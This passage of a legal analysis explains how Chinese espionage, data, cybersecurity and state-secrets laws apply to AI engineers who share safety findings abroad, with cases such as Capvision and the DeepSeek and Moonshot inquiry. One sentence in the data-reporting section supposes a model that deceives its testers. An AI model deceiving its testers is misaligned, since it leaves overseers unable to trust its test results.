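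The word "illegally" gives the engineer some defence. Handing over a state secret without permission is plainly illegal, but the law does not specify whether breaking an employer's confidentiality rules is enough to make a disclosure illegal. It contains no exception for good motives or for disclosures in the public interest, and it can apply even if the engineer was not paid.

The lack of a secrecy stamp may not protect the engineer. Under Article 5 of the court's interpretation, people who supply an unmarked item that they know or should know concerns national security can be convicted as if they had supplied a state secret. Article 38 of the Counter-Espionage Law allows national or provincial secrecy authorities to assess, during a suspected criminal case, whether material was a state secret or intelligence, so the engineer may learn its status only after sending the report.

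The interpretation sets a maximum of five years in prison for supplying intelligence or a state secret of the lowest level. The sentence rises to between five and ten years if the disclosure seriously harms national security, and to between ten years and life if the harm is especially serious. Courts may impose the death penalty in the most serious cases.

The interpretation has a separate provision on posting to the open internet, which mentions only state secrets and refers serious cases to the Criminal Law's article on leaks. An engineer who publishes unclassified results publicly may therefore be slightly safer than one who emails them to a foreign institute. Relying on this difference would be unwise, since a prosecutor could argue that a public post also provides the results to foreigners.

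A December 2022 draft of the law would have made it espionage to give spy organisations information such as security vulnerabilities in critical information infrastructure. After legislators and members of the public asked for a clearer account of online spying, the drafters replaced this clause with the one on cyberattacks. The final law therefore does not single out vulnerability reports, but a report about a serious flaw can still fall under the general wording on data related to national security, which applies to any foreign recipient, not only spy organisations.

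### The duties of citizens and employers

Article 7 forbids citizens to harm the country's security, honour or interests, and requires companies to prevent and stop espionage. Under Article 8, every citizen and organisation must support and assist counter-espionage work and keep the secrets they learn from it. Anyone who discovers espionage must promptly report it to the state security organs.

Under Article 12, employers must take precautions against espionage, educate their staff about national security and organise them to prevent spying. The Ministry of State Security's 2021 rules on precautions provide much of the detail. They require every employer to train staff, report suspicious conduct and help the state security organs with their lawful tasks.

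"Key units" have heavier duties. The state security organs choose them with other departments, considering their industry, the secrets they hold, their foreign links and any past security incidents. The rules provide for written notice to the company but not for a public list. A key unit must vet people before they start in posts with access to secrets and have them sign an undertaking. It must also have these employees, and those who deal with foreigners, report national security matters to the unit. It briefs staff before they go abroad and interviews them afterwards. Operators of critical information infrastructure must vet people in key posts even if the operators are not designated as key units.

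With approval from the head of a city-level bureau, officers may inspect any employer's precautions against espionage, read its files and test its networks, including remotely if they give notice. If they find failings, or if someone at the company commits espionage, they can order improvements and summon its managers for a talk. The 2023 law adds warnings and public criticism where a company's failings cause harm. It sets no fine for poor precautions, but a manager who has been summoned has good reason to discourage engineers from writing to foreign laboratories.

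### Questioning, refusal and obstruction

When officers investigate espionage or collect evidence, Article 32 requires the people and organisations concerned to answer truthfully and forbids them to refuse. Under Article 26, officers may also read and take relevant documents and data, and those who hold them must cooperate. Telecoms and internet companies must give "necessary support and assistance" to espionage investigations under Article 41. The National People's Congress set the following maximum penalties for individuals in cases that do not amount to a crime:

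| Conduct | Article | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committing espionage or knowingly helping someone who does | 54 | 15 days' detention and a fine of 50,000 yuan, or of five times any illegal gains of at least 50,000 yuan |
| Refusing evidence about another person's espionage crime, while knowing of the crime | 60 | 10 days' detention and a fine of 30,000 yuan |
| Intentionally obstructing officers on a lawful task | 60 | The same |
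| Leaking state secrets about counter-espionage work | 60 | The same |
| Illegally obtaining or holding state secrets | 61 | 10 days' detention |
| Refusing to cooperate when officers need data | 59 | Penalties under the Data Security Law |

Article 32 requires everyone whom an espionage inquiry concerns to answer questions, but the specific penalty for refusing, in Article 60, applies only to people who know that someone else has committed an espionage crime. An engineer who refuses to discuss a colleague's travels without knowing that the colleague is a spy breaks Article 32 but does not clearly fall under that penalty. To punish the engineer, officers would have to show intentional obstruction, or ask for records and rely on the rule about data.

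The law limits these powers more precisely than the National Intelligence Law does. Taking documents or data requires approval from the head of a city-level bureau or above, and officers may not go beyond what the task needs. At least two officers must take part. They can question a person under summons for up to eight hours, or 24 hours in complex cases that may lead to detention or a criminal charge. Under Article 11, they may use the information they obtain only for counter-espionage work. A person who disputes a fine or other administrative penalty from a state security bureau can apply for reconsideration within 60 days and then sue within 15 days of the result, although deportation decisions are final.

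Jerome Cohen, an American scholar of Chinese law, gave these safeguards little weight, writing in *The New Amendments to the PRC's Counter-Espionage Law* that the secret police are free to ignore the text when they think it desirable. A company lawyer can still cite the procedures when asking for an approval document, but cannot use them to force an agency to comply.

### How this differs from a duty to help intelligence work

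A counter-espionage request normally follows suspected spying, and the recipient mostly has to hand over existing information. The duty to assist under the National Intelligence Law does not require suspected spying, although Tanner noted in Lawfare that the two laws give officers many of the same powers over property and premises.

The Counter-Espionage Law does not expressly require anyone to build a new tool, such as a message-sorting model. An agency could try to require such work under the general duty of assistance in Article 8, but that would stretch the article. Even under that reading, the work would have to serve counter-espionage.

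Article 70 loosens this limit by allowing the state security organs to use the relevant provisions of the Counter-Espionage Law when they deal with other acts that endanger national security. An engineer can therefore face these powers in an investigation that is not about spying.

### The 2017 implementing rules

Backer (2023) notes in *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China* that regulations and administrative practice fill in much of what the statute leaves vague. Li Keqiang, then premier, signed the main implementing rules on 22 November 2017. Their Article 8 lists fabricating or distorting facts, and publishing or spreading text or information that endangers national security.

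The Government of Canada publication on the intelligence law describes spreading such information as an "espionage-related offence". The rules, however, list it among acts "other than" espionage that endanger national security, along with terrorism and attempts to split the country. The state security organs can still investigate it with many of the powers they have for investigating espionage.

The wording leaves unclear whether a true statement can qualify. In the Chinese text, only a comma separates distorting facts from publishing harmful information, so the whole phrase may describe a single act that involves false or distorted material. The English version on the ministry's reporting website puts "or" between the parts, which would also cover accurate information. The narrower reading is natural because the phrase opens with fabrication, but an engineer who publishes an accurate and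 embarrassing safety report could not be sure that officials would adopt it. For acts that are not crimes, Article 19 of the rules provides for discipline by the relevant department and a warning from the state security organs.

The 2017 rules are probably still in force where they agree with the 2023 law. That law does not repeal them, and no separate repeal appears to have been published. In 2026 the deputy justice minister Wu Zeng told a press conference that the government had reviewed all of its more than 600 regulations, and that 28 laws and regulations had been repealed in recent rounds. Wu did not name the 2017 rules in the reported remarks. Daum said in 2023 that the revised law had absorbed parts of them.

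Their details are out of date, however. They cite article numbers from the 2014 law and let any state security organ stop suspects from leaving China, a power the new statute reserves for provincial-level bodies and above. Where the two conflict, the statute prevails. The list in Article 8 does not obviously conflict with the statute, because the statute's Article 70 keeps the category of other acts that endanger national security without defining it.

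### The Capvision case

Capvision, an expert network, pays people with inside knowledge of an industry to answer clients' questions, mostly by telephone. Asia Times reports that former Bain consultants and Morgan Stanley bankers founded it in 2008 and that it has headquarters in Shanghai and New York. On 8 May 2023, Chinese state television reported on raids at its offices in several cities. The East is Read's *China publicizes State Security investigation into consulting firm Capvision* translates the broadcast.

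The programme's main case concerned a senior researcher at a large state-owned company, whom it named only as Han. His post gave him access to secrets, and his employer did not allow outside work. He joined Capvision as an expert in 2015 and said he would not advise foreign clients. During his third consultation he refused to discuss a product's costs and profit margins, and by his account a Capvision employee then offered to double the fee.

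Over several years Han gave more than a hundred consultations. Over 60% of them were for overseas clients, whose identities Capvision had concealed from him. According to an officer, he also downloaded nearly 5,000 files from his employer's network. The secrecy authorities concluded that he had given foreigners three state secrets, 13 items of intelligence and 18 trade secrets. A court sentenced him to six years in prison for stealing, spying out and illegally providing state secrets and intelligence.

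The programme also described Lei, who had worked for a large defence company and told a client about the stock of a military aircraft. Prosecutors charged Lei with illegally providing military information, and the secrecy authorities found that he had disclosed six state secrets. An officer accused Capvision of leaving employees to judge for themselves which questions were sensitive. The programme reported that the authorities had dealt with the company under the law, but it did not state the penalty.

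These details come from the investigators and from people speaking on state television, so outsiders cannot check them against a court file. If they are accurate, the case confirms that a recipient can be a commercial client and that the authorities treat "intelligence" as a separate category. It is a weaker guide to how the law applies to safety reports, because Han sold information for years and took thousands of files. It also cannot show the effect of the wider definition, because the broadcast came almost two months before the revised law took effect.

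### Business fears and publicised prosecutions

Foreign companies worried that the revision would turn ordinary research into a crime. Craig Allen, president of the US-China Business Council, wrote that some routine business activities "now risk being considered espionage", as quoted in Hot Air's *China's intentionally vague new espionage law is aimed at western companies* (2023). The lawyer Lester Ross of the American Chamber of Commerce in China feared that people would stop gathering the information their companies need, according to investingLive's *China's new espionage law likely to discourage foreign capital inflow* (2023). Japan's CISTEC warned in its July 2025 journal that officials could use data law's concept of "important data" when applying the spying law.

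In early 2023, the authorities detained five Chinese employees of Mintz Group, an American due diligence firm, and closed its Beijing office. They also questioned staff at the Shanghai office of Bain, a consultancy, and took computers and phones but detained nobody, The China Project reports. These actions gave companies reason to worry, but they came before the revised law took effect, and a raid does not show that a court would treat market research as espionage.

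The convictions the authorities publicise mostly involve secrets or contact with spy agencies. The Independent's *Chinese engineer sentenced to death for leaking state secrets* describes Liu, a former assistant engineer at a research institute, who copied classified papers before leaving and travelled abroad to sell them. A deputy manager at a rare earth company was jailed for eleven and a half years for illegally providing state secrets and for bribery, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese spy agency says foreign agents targeting rare earth and food technology*. Far less is public about many foreign defendants, and news of a sentence can take more than a year to emerge, as Hong Kong Free Press' *China says it jailed British national for 5 years in 2022* (2024) shows.

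Song, an unemployed man, was punished even though his case involved no state secret. China Daily's *10th Anniversary of National Security Education* reports that he collected public information about a research institution and, posing as a researcher, offered it to a foreign intelligence agency. The state security organs imposed an administrative penalty because he had tried to defect to the agency. His case therefore does not show that they would punish someone for sending public information to an ordinary foreign scientist.

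The case of Wang, a former head of a state company's overseas branch, is closer to an ordinary disclosure. While applying to emigrate, he gave foreign entities papers that included documents the authorities classed as intelligence, and a court sentenced him to six years in prison (Global Times, *China's national security authorities reveal new espionage case involving immigration documents*, 2023). Phoebe Zhang reports in *Ex-head of Chinese state-owned company jailed for 6 years on spying charges* that the papers went to the country where he hoped to settle. Six years is above the five-year limit for minor cases involving only intelligence, so the court probably found that the disclosure caused serious harm or that the papers included a state secret.

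## The Data Security Law: state demands for data and technical help

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, governs how organisations in China handle data. Officers can use it to demand data from an engineer's company, and regulators can use it to punish people who send data abroad. Article 3 defines data as any record of information "in electronic or other form", according to *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), a translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. That definition covers chat logs, model weights and test notes on paper.

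### How officers obtain data from a company

Article 35 applies when the police or the state security organs need data to safeguard national security or investigate a crime. They must go through "strict approval procedures" under the relevant state rules, and the organisations and individuals concerned must cooperate. The article does not require a court order or name the official who approves the request. It also does not require officers to show the company their approval, and it gives the company no way to contest the demand.

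Other statutes fill part of this gap. The Counter-Espionage Law, for example, requires approval from the head of a city-level bureau in spying cases. For national security work in general, Article 35 refers only to rules it does not name.

The draft law that the legislature published in 2020 had almost the same wording. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data Security Law* (2020) suggested that the provision could be a step towards limiting Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law, which has no such procedure. But it also asked what the procedures would be, who would oversee them, and whether companies could contest a demand except through private negotiation. The final law leaves these questions open. It also does not make Article 35 the only lawful way to obtain company data, so an agency could presumably still rely on Article 14. But a company lawyer can cite Article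 35 when asking officers which rule they are following and who approved the request.

Article 35 mentions only the police and the state security organs, so military intelligence officers would need a different legal basis. Its verb, 调取, means to retrieve something that already exists. Officers can therefore use the article to get a chatbot's conversation logs, but it is a poor basis for ordering an engineer to build a tool that sorts them.

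### What refusal costs

Under the official Chinese text of Article 48, a company that refuses to hand over data is fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the managers and other staff directly responsible are fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The authorities also warn the company and order it to correct its conduct, so paying the fine does not end the duty to hand over the data.

The table compares these amounts with the fines for related conduct. The row on technical support comes from JETRO's translation of the Cybersecurity Law, and the other rows come from the official text of the Data Security Law.

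| Conduct | Fine for the company (yuan) | Fine for responsible staff (yuan) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing data to the police or state security organs | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Failing to give them technical support, if the company ignores an order to comply or the case is serious | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Giving data to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval | 100,000–1 million; 1–5 million if the consequences are serious | 10,000–100,000; 50,000–500,000 if the consequences are serious |
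| Illegally sending important data abroad | 100,000–1 million; 1–10 million in serious cases | 10,000–100,000; 100,000–1 million in serious cases |
| Breaking the core data rules and endangering national interests | 2–10 million | None specified |

A company that hands data to a foreign police force can therefore face a fine ten times the maximum for refusing the Chinese police. In serious cases the authorities can also close the business or revoke its licence. Article 48 provides for neither penalty when a company refuses a Chinese agency. The difference was at least partly deliberate. In the final version of the law, the legislature sharply raised the maximum fines for giving data to foreign authorities, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun.

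A fine of 500,000 yuan is trivial for a large AI company, and its dependence on regulators matters more. Stan (2026) notes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the Cyberspace Administration licenses AI services for the domestic market and can order companies to withdraw products. A company that refused a state security bureau would have to consider how other agencies might react.

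Individuals face only fines under Article 48 of the Data Security Law, a much lighter penalty than the detention of up to 15 days that the National Intelligence Law allows for obstruction. The same fines apply to refusals in spying cases. But Article 52 preserves police penalties and prosecution for conduct that also breaks public order or criminal law. An engineer who openly declines to export a file would probably risk only a fine under the Data Security Law, although an agency could still try to call the refusal obstruction under another statute.

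Article 48 is easiest to apply when the company itself refuses. The staff "directly responsible" could then include an engineer who blocks access on a manager's orders. If an engineer refuses but a colleague hands over the same data, it is less clear that the authorities can punish the engineer's refusal, although Article 35 binds individuals too.

Companies may have more room to bargain than the law's text suggests. DigiChina refers to negotiations out of public view, which implies that some demands are open to discussion. A company could ask to narrow a demand to fewer accounts or a shorter date range. An engineer who objects to the whole request has much less room to bargain.

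### Technical support under the Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to do more than hand over records. Under Article 30, they must give "technical support and assistance" to the police and the state security organs in their lawful work to safeguard national security and investigate crimes. The quotation is from a translation of the current version by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

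Older commentary cites this duty as Article 28. The number changed on 1 January 2026, when an amendment inserting new articles earlier in the law, including one on AI, took effect. The duty itself did not change. *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes network operators' obligations as the same as before.

Network operators are those who own or manage networks or provide network services, which clearly includes a company with a public chatbot. An engineer who works there is normally not a network operator, so the duty reaches the engineer through the employer's instructions.

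The penalty is in Article 70, which CSET's translation leaves out. In JETRO's translation, the authorities first order the company to comply, and they impose fines only if it refuses or the case is serious. This gives a company slightly more time to argue than Article 48 of the Data Security Law, which imposes a fine for the refusal itself.

The law does not define technical support. Decrypting stored messages and explaining a log format are natural examples. It is less clear whether officers could require a company to build a model that sorts intercepted messages. Article 30 does not limit the help to existing tools, and it lacks the word "necessary", which appears in Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law. But the article is in a chapter on operating networks securely, and it binds companies because they run networks. This suggests that the duty covers help with their own systems and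 users, not general software development for the state.

The narrower reading seems better, but an agency that wanted a new tool would find more support in Article 30 than in Article 35 of the Data Security Law.

### Would a foreign AI safety institute count as law enforcement?

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement institutions without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Those authorities must handle foreign requests for data under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity.

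The 2020 draft covered cases in which foreign law enforcement bodies needed to consult data in China. The final wording adds judicial bodies, and its prohibition applies even without a request. It therefore applies to an engineer who volunteers internal records to a foreign prosecutor.

Article 36 probably does not apply to an engineer who sends test results to an institute that only tests AI models and publishes research. Such an institute is not a court or law enforcement body in any ordinary sense, even if a government funds it. The article could apply if the institute belongs to a regulator that investigates and fines companies. The Chinese term for law enforcement, 执法, commonly covers the work of administrative regulators as well as the police, so an official could reasonably apply the article to such a body. Sending data to a research institute would also be risky if the engineer knows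 it will pass the data to a prosecutor, since an official could treat this as providing the data to the prosecutor indirectly.

Article 36 applies to data stored in mainland China, so it does not obviously cover test results that a Chinese company keeps only on a server in Singapore. It may also not cover a spoken description of a dangerous model, because the law defines data as a record of information. Even if Article 36 does not apply, the Counter-Espionage Law covers a much wider group of foreign recipients, and secrecy law may forbid the disclosure regardless of who receives it.

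An engineer can report some concerns to the Chinese authorities. Article 12 of the Data Security Law lets anyone report violations of that law to the relevant department, which must handle the report promptly and keep the person's identity confidential. Article 15 of the Cybersecurity Law has a similar rule for acts that endanger cybersecurity. An engineer whose company leaks user conversations could use these channels, but they are less suited to a concern that a model deceives its testers, because the deception may break neither law.

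### Are training data, model weights or test results protected classes?

The Data Security Law grades data by their importance to economic and social development and by the harm that would result if they were altered, destroyed, leaked or misused. Article 21 protects two classes, "important data" and "core data". Important data are those listed for special protection in official catalogues, the detailed versions of which are drawn up by regional authorities and industry regulators. Core data relate to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests, and are subject to stricter rules. Han Kun notes that core data first appeared in the final version of the law.

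The statute does not place training data, model weights or safety test results in either class. Article 5 of a State Council regulation on network data, in force since January 2025, repeats the statute's grading criteria and also names none of the three. Any more specific classification would come from the catalogues, so it may differ between industries and regions.

Whether data counts as important data probably depends more on its contents than on the label "AI data". A training set of public web pages would be hard to describe as important data, but one that contains detailed records of a regional power grid might well qualify. The same applies to test results. For example, a report that a chatbot gives bad medical advice is unlikely to qualify.

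Model weights are harder to classify because they are not readable records, although a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. DeepSeek and the Beijing company Moonshot AI publish open models that people abroad can download. A rule that treated all model weights as important data would be hard to reconcile with this practice. An unreleased model trained on restricted government data could still be treated differently.

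Classifying data as important restricts its transfer abroad. Under Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law, operators of critical information infrastructure must store important data in China and pass a security assessment before sending it out of the country. Article 31 of the Data Security Law leaves the rules for other companies to the Cyberspace Administration and other departments. The restriction applies regardless of the recipient, so it can cover transfers to a university or an AI safety institute even when Article 36 does not apply. An engineer who sends important data to such a body could count as one of the staff "directly responsible" and, in a serious case, be fined up to 1 million yuan.

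### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 China's Cyberspace Administration reportedly began investigating the AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot after Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused them of routing sensitive user data to Claude. The original account, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, cites people with knowledge of the matter.

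In a 154-page report on 10 September, Anthropic alleged that seven Chinese companies had passed customers' requests to Claude in order to collect its answers. Companies can train their own models on such answers, a technique known as distillation. Stan puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of them, Moonshot for about 23 million and DeepSeek for more than 12.1 million within 14 days in July. Anthropic said that Moonshot forwarded requests without telling its users. Anthropic also counted almost 300,000 requests from 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period.

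The prompts contained names, email addresses, company information and other confidential data from hundreds of users, according to Anthropic's report as quoted by Gizmodo and relayed by a Ukrainian news site. The Israeli outlet ynet reports that some of the information related to military facilities. Anthropic competes with these companies and has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly when Stan wrote on 22 September.

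The Cyberspace Administration summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. The Russian state agency Sputnik, summarising the Western coverage, says that officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees to find out how serious the leak was. The officials reportedly feared that the companies had exposed sensitive military, police and corporate data to the United States. Stan reported that the inquiry was still open and that the regulator had not decided on a penalty. Rahmoune (2026) reports in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* that other Chinese AI companies have since begun their own audits. These later articles largely repeat The Information's reporting, so they add little independent confirmation.

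Alibaba's campaign was by far the largest, yet it is not the focus of the inquiry, which suggests that the regulator is more concerned about Chinese data leaving the country than about distillation. US law enforcement and intelligence agencies had said on 8 September that the Chinese government might have known about distillation by six Chinese companies. China's foreign ministry called on the United States to stop making false accusations.

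Article 36 does not fit the alleged conduct, because Anthropic is a private company, not a foreign law enforcement body. The regulator would have a stronger case under the rules on sending important data abroad if the prompts included such data. Personal information law could apply to the names and email addresses, and secrecy law to details of military sites. Article 35 also seems not to be the basis for the questioning, since the Cyberspace Administration is neither a police force nor a state security organ. It has its own powers under Article 44 of the Data Security Law, which lets regulators summon organisations and individuals for talks about serious data risks, and Article 51 of the Cybersecurity Law, which requires network operators to cooperate with lawful inspections. Article 70 of the Cybersecurity Law sets the same fines for refusing or obstructing an inspection as for withholding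 technical support.

Employees can be at risk in such a case without meaning to disclose anything. An engineer who wrote the code that forwarded the prompts could count as "directly responsible", even if the engineer only wanted to improve a product. A safety researcher who tested a foreign model with real user conversations would run a similar risk, but could reduce it considerably by writing artificial prompts instead.

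## The State Secrets Law: what an employee may not disclose

Data law controls where a company's records may go, and secrecy law also covers what a person says aloud. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets dates from 1988, and the NPC Standing Committee revised it for the second time in February 2024. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision passed after two readings, although most laws have three.

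Article 5 imposes the duty of secrecy on every citizen and company as well as on state bodies. 任 (2026), writing in *“4·15”全民国家安全教育日* for National Security Education Day, gives the official view that secrecy has no "outsiders" and that people are wrong to think it concerns only state bodies and staff with access to secrets.

### How information becomes a state secret

Article 2 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that concerns national security and interests, that the authorities have classified by legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a set time. A fact is therefore not a state secret just because it is sensitive.

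Article 13 lists the subject areas state secrets can fall under: major state decisions, defence, foreign affairs, economic and social development, science and technology, state security work, and criminal investigations. The national secrecy administration can add others. For information in these areas to count as a state secret, it is enough that a leak "may harm" the country's security and interests. WilmerHale points out that the revision kept this broad definition, which leaves the government discretion over whom to prosecute.

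The law has three levels of secrecy. Translators name them differently, and some call the lowest level "secret".

| Level | Harm from a leak | Usual maximum period | Who may classify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top secret (绝密) | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies, and organisations they authorise |
| Secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | The same, plus city-level bodies and organisations they authorise |
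| Confidential (秘密) | Some harm | 10 years | The same as for secret |

Officials classify information using catalogues that list specific matters and state how secret each one is, for how long, and who may know it. The national secrecy administration writes the catalogues, alone or with the central body responsible for the field, and the Central Military Commission writes the military ones. Under the secrecy administration's 2025 classification rules, the authorities publish a catalogue only "within the relevant scope", and its contents can themselves be a state secret. An engineer at a private company may therefore be unable to read the list that officials use to decide whether a piece of research is secret.

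A private AI company cannot classify information on its own authority. A state body can give it that power in writing, normally for no more than five years, if the company does classified work for that body or regularly produces state secrets (an average of at least six a year over three years). But a company needs no authorisation to classify what it produces from a matter someone else has classified. If its output repeats, summarises, compiles or adds detail to the secret, the company must classify that output at the same level. A test report on a classified military model could easily meet this description.

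Data that are harmless separately can also become secret when combined. If a combined dataset is precise or large enough to meet the law's test and no catalogue covers it, an organisation that handles state secrets must protect it provisionally and ask the central body for its field to decide whether it is secret.

The 2025 rules forbid officials from classifying some matters, including those that need to be widely known to the public and those already lawfully public. A body that classifies something must mark it with its secrecy level and how long it stays secret. If the body cannot mark the item, it must give written notice to the people or organisations allowed to know about it.

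### Certification after a leak

Material without a secrecy mark may still be a state secret. Article 53 gives the national and provincial secrecy administrations the same power to assess material in leak cases that the Counter-Espionage Law gives them in spying cases. The State Council's implementing regulation, in force since September 2024, allows 30 days for the assessment, not counting time spent consulting experts, and the head of the administration can extend this by another 30 days. The authorities handling the case apply for the assessment certificate, and the regulation contains no procedure for a suspect to request one or contest the result.

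It is less clear whether certification can make something a secret retroactively. Arguably, it cannot, because Article 2 requires classification by legal procedure and the Chinese term for certification, 鉴定, means examining what a thing already is. On this reading, officials can recognise an unmarked secret, such as a passage copied from a classified plan, but cannot make test results secret if nobody had classified them.

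However, the regulation requires officials to decide according to secrecy law and the catalogues, not to check whether anyone completed the procedure beforehand. The Supreme People's Court's rule on unmarked items also supports the wider power. It applies to people who knew or should have known that an item concerned national security.

The narrower reading fits the definition better, but it may not protect a defendant. The same officials can certify material as "intelligence", which need not be classified under the court's definition.

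Under the secrecy administration's rules on leak cases, in force since 2018, a person leaks a state secret if they let it go beyond the group permitted to know it, unless they can prove that nobody unauthorised learned it. Sending a state secret over the internet without approved protection also counts as a leak, even if only the intended person reads it.

### What the 2024 revision changed

The revision wrote the Party's leadership of secrecy work into Article 3. This probably changed little in practice. In an official interview, the head of the secrecy administration called Party leadership a long tradition that the law now states clearly (translated by Geotechnopolit in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*).

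The changes for internet companies are more concrete. NPC Observer's comparison of the old and new texts shows that the 2010 law already required them to stop transmitting leaked secrets, keep records, report the leak and delete the information when told to. Article 34 of the new law adds a general duty to manage what users publish. The implementing regulation requires network operators to have a system for handling complaints about secrecy violations and an emergency plan for leaks. An operator that fails to contain a leak or to cooperate with an investigation faces a warning and, in serious cases, a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Responsible staff face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If an engineer posts a safety finding on the employer's platform and the company suspects it contains a state secret, the company must take it down and report it.

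Companies that do classified work must show that they can manage secrets. Article 41 requires official approval for four kinds of work: handling documents and media that contain secrets, integrating classified information systems, researching and producing weapons, and building classified military facilities. The regulation generally requires a company to have existed for at least a year, to have had no leak in the past year and to use only Chinese nationals on the classified work. The client must sign secrecy agreements with the organisations and individuals involved, so an engineer may have a personal secrecy agreement as well as an employment contract.

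The secrecy administration can revoke a company's approval if the company discovers an actual or possible leak and does not report it in time. A manager who hears that an engineer has spoken to outsiders therefore has a strong commercial reason to report the engineer.

Law firms saw these changes as fairly narrow. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* concluded that they mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. Provinces have since added their own rules. Henan's rules, in force since February 2026, repeat a national requirement that state bodies and organisations handling secrets include secrecy in their staff's annual appraisals.

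### Secrecy-related personnel

The strictest limits apply to secrecy-related personnel, whom the law defines by their posts and grades as core, important or general according to their access. The law covers posts in organisations that handle state secrets, which can include a private contractor, as well as government staff, though Geotechnopolit describes the limits as rules for government staff.

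The employer must vet a person before they start in a post that involves state secrets, and the police or state security organs can help if asked. The employee receives training and signs a secrecy undertaking. They need official approval to travel abroad, and the authorities must refuse it if they think the trip would endanger national security or seriously damage national interests. The employee must also report on their circumstances while abroad.

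When an employee leaves a post with access to state secrets, the employer takes back classified material, cancels their access and sets a restricted period (脱密期), whose length the law does not fix. The legislature restricted people's next jobs during this period in 2010 and added restrictions on leaving China in 2024. Article 46 forbids jobs and travel only where they violate the rules. *China's secrets law could mean new risks linked to 'work secrets'* (Radio Free Asia, 2024) quotes state television as saying that such people "are not allowed to work or leave the country", which overstates the restrictions.

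The duty of secrecy continues after the restricted period ends. The revised law entitles people to benefits or compensation, under state rules, if secrecy restrictions affect their rights. If an employee leaves without permission, the employer must report it to the secrecy administration, which can work with other departments to take unspecified "measures". An engineer who objects to a classified project can therefore ask to leave it, but should not expect to travel freely or talk about it afterwards.

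These articles do not apply to employees who never held a classified post, although officials have restricted some AI staff's travel by other means.

### Do work secrets bind ordinary companies?

Article 64, which covers "work secrets", caused most of the alarm about the revision. Work secrets are matters that state bodies and certain organisations produce or obtain while performing their functions, and that are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. Reuters' *China broadens law on state secrets to include ‘work secrets’* (2024) presented the article as a widening of restricted information. Asia Times reported that the precautions for state secrets should apply to work secrets too. Geotechnopolit replied that the article applies to government bodies and related entities, not to the general public or businesses.

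The law's text mostly supports Geotechnopolit's reading. Article 64 requires "机关、单位" to take necessary measures to protect work secrets under separate rules. Article 7 defines the phrase as state bodies and organisations whose work involves state secrets, which excludes an AI company with no classified work. The legislature's law committee recommended separate rules because work secrets are not state secrets, and the 2025 classification rules forbid officials to classify them as state secrets. Asia Times is wrong to read Article 64 as applying the state-secret precautions to work secrets.

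Civil servants already had a duty to keep work secrets before the revision, under the Civil Servant Law of 2005. The State Secrets Law's implementing regulation has central state bodies define the work secrets in their own fields and provides for discipline of responsible staff if a leak is serious. It sets no penalty for a member of the public who repeats a work secret.

Geotechnopolit's reassurance needs two qualifications. First, a company with a classified contract is probably an organisation that handles state secrets, and its client may also pass it work secrets and require it to guard them. Second, the Counter-Espionage Law requires every citizen to keep any secrets they know about counter-espionage work, so an engineer whom officers have questioned could have this duty without any contract.

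The category of work secrets is vague, as critics said. The October 2023 draft would have covered leaks that hinder an organisation's normal functions or harm national security or the public interest. In a commentary quoted by Radio Free Asia, Jeremy Daum wrote that the final wording "seems even broader" and could lead to "overzealous identification" of work secrets. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* also found the term poorly defined, but regarded most of the revision as modernisation. For an ordinary AI company, the most likely effect is that officials become less willing to share drafts and explanations.

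### When disclosure becomes a crime

The State Secrets Law itself punishes individuals quite mildly. Article 57 provides for discipline and confiscation of illegal gains. If official discipline does not apply to a person, the secrecy administration presses their organisation to deal with them. Article 62 leaves anything more serious to the Criminal Law, where four articles matter most.

The main legal danger for an employee who contacts someone abroad is Article 111 of the Criminal Law, which covers supplying state secrets or intelligence to foreign recipients. Penalties range from a few years in prison in minor cases to life imprisonment or death in the most serious.

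Two other articles apply even when there is no foreign recipient. Article 282 covers illegally obtaining state secrets, so an engineer who gathers classified files to support a complaint could commit a crime before showing them to anyone. Article 398 covers leaks, including serious cases of posting state secrets online.

Article 219-1, on commercial espionage, covers trade secrets supplied to foreign recipients, even if the information has no connection with national security. An employee who discloses nothing that looks like a state secret can still commit a crime by sending a company's confidential code abroad.

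### Trade secrets and employment contracts

Most of what an AI engineer knows is more likely to be a trade secret than a state secret. New rules on trade secrets took effect in June 2026. China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) explains that they rank as ministry rules because the State Administration for Market Regulation issued them, though English-language commentary often calls them regulations.

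The regulations translated in National Law Review's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026) define a trade secret as commercial information that is not publicly known, has value and is protected by reasonable measures. They expressly mention algorithms, code and data, and failed experiments can also qualify. Internal safety tests, including those a model failed, would normally meet this definition.

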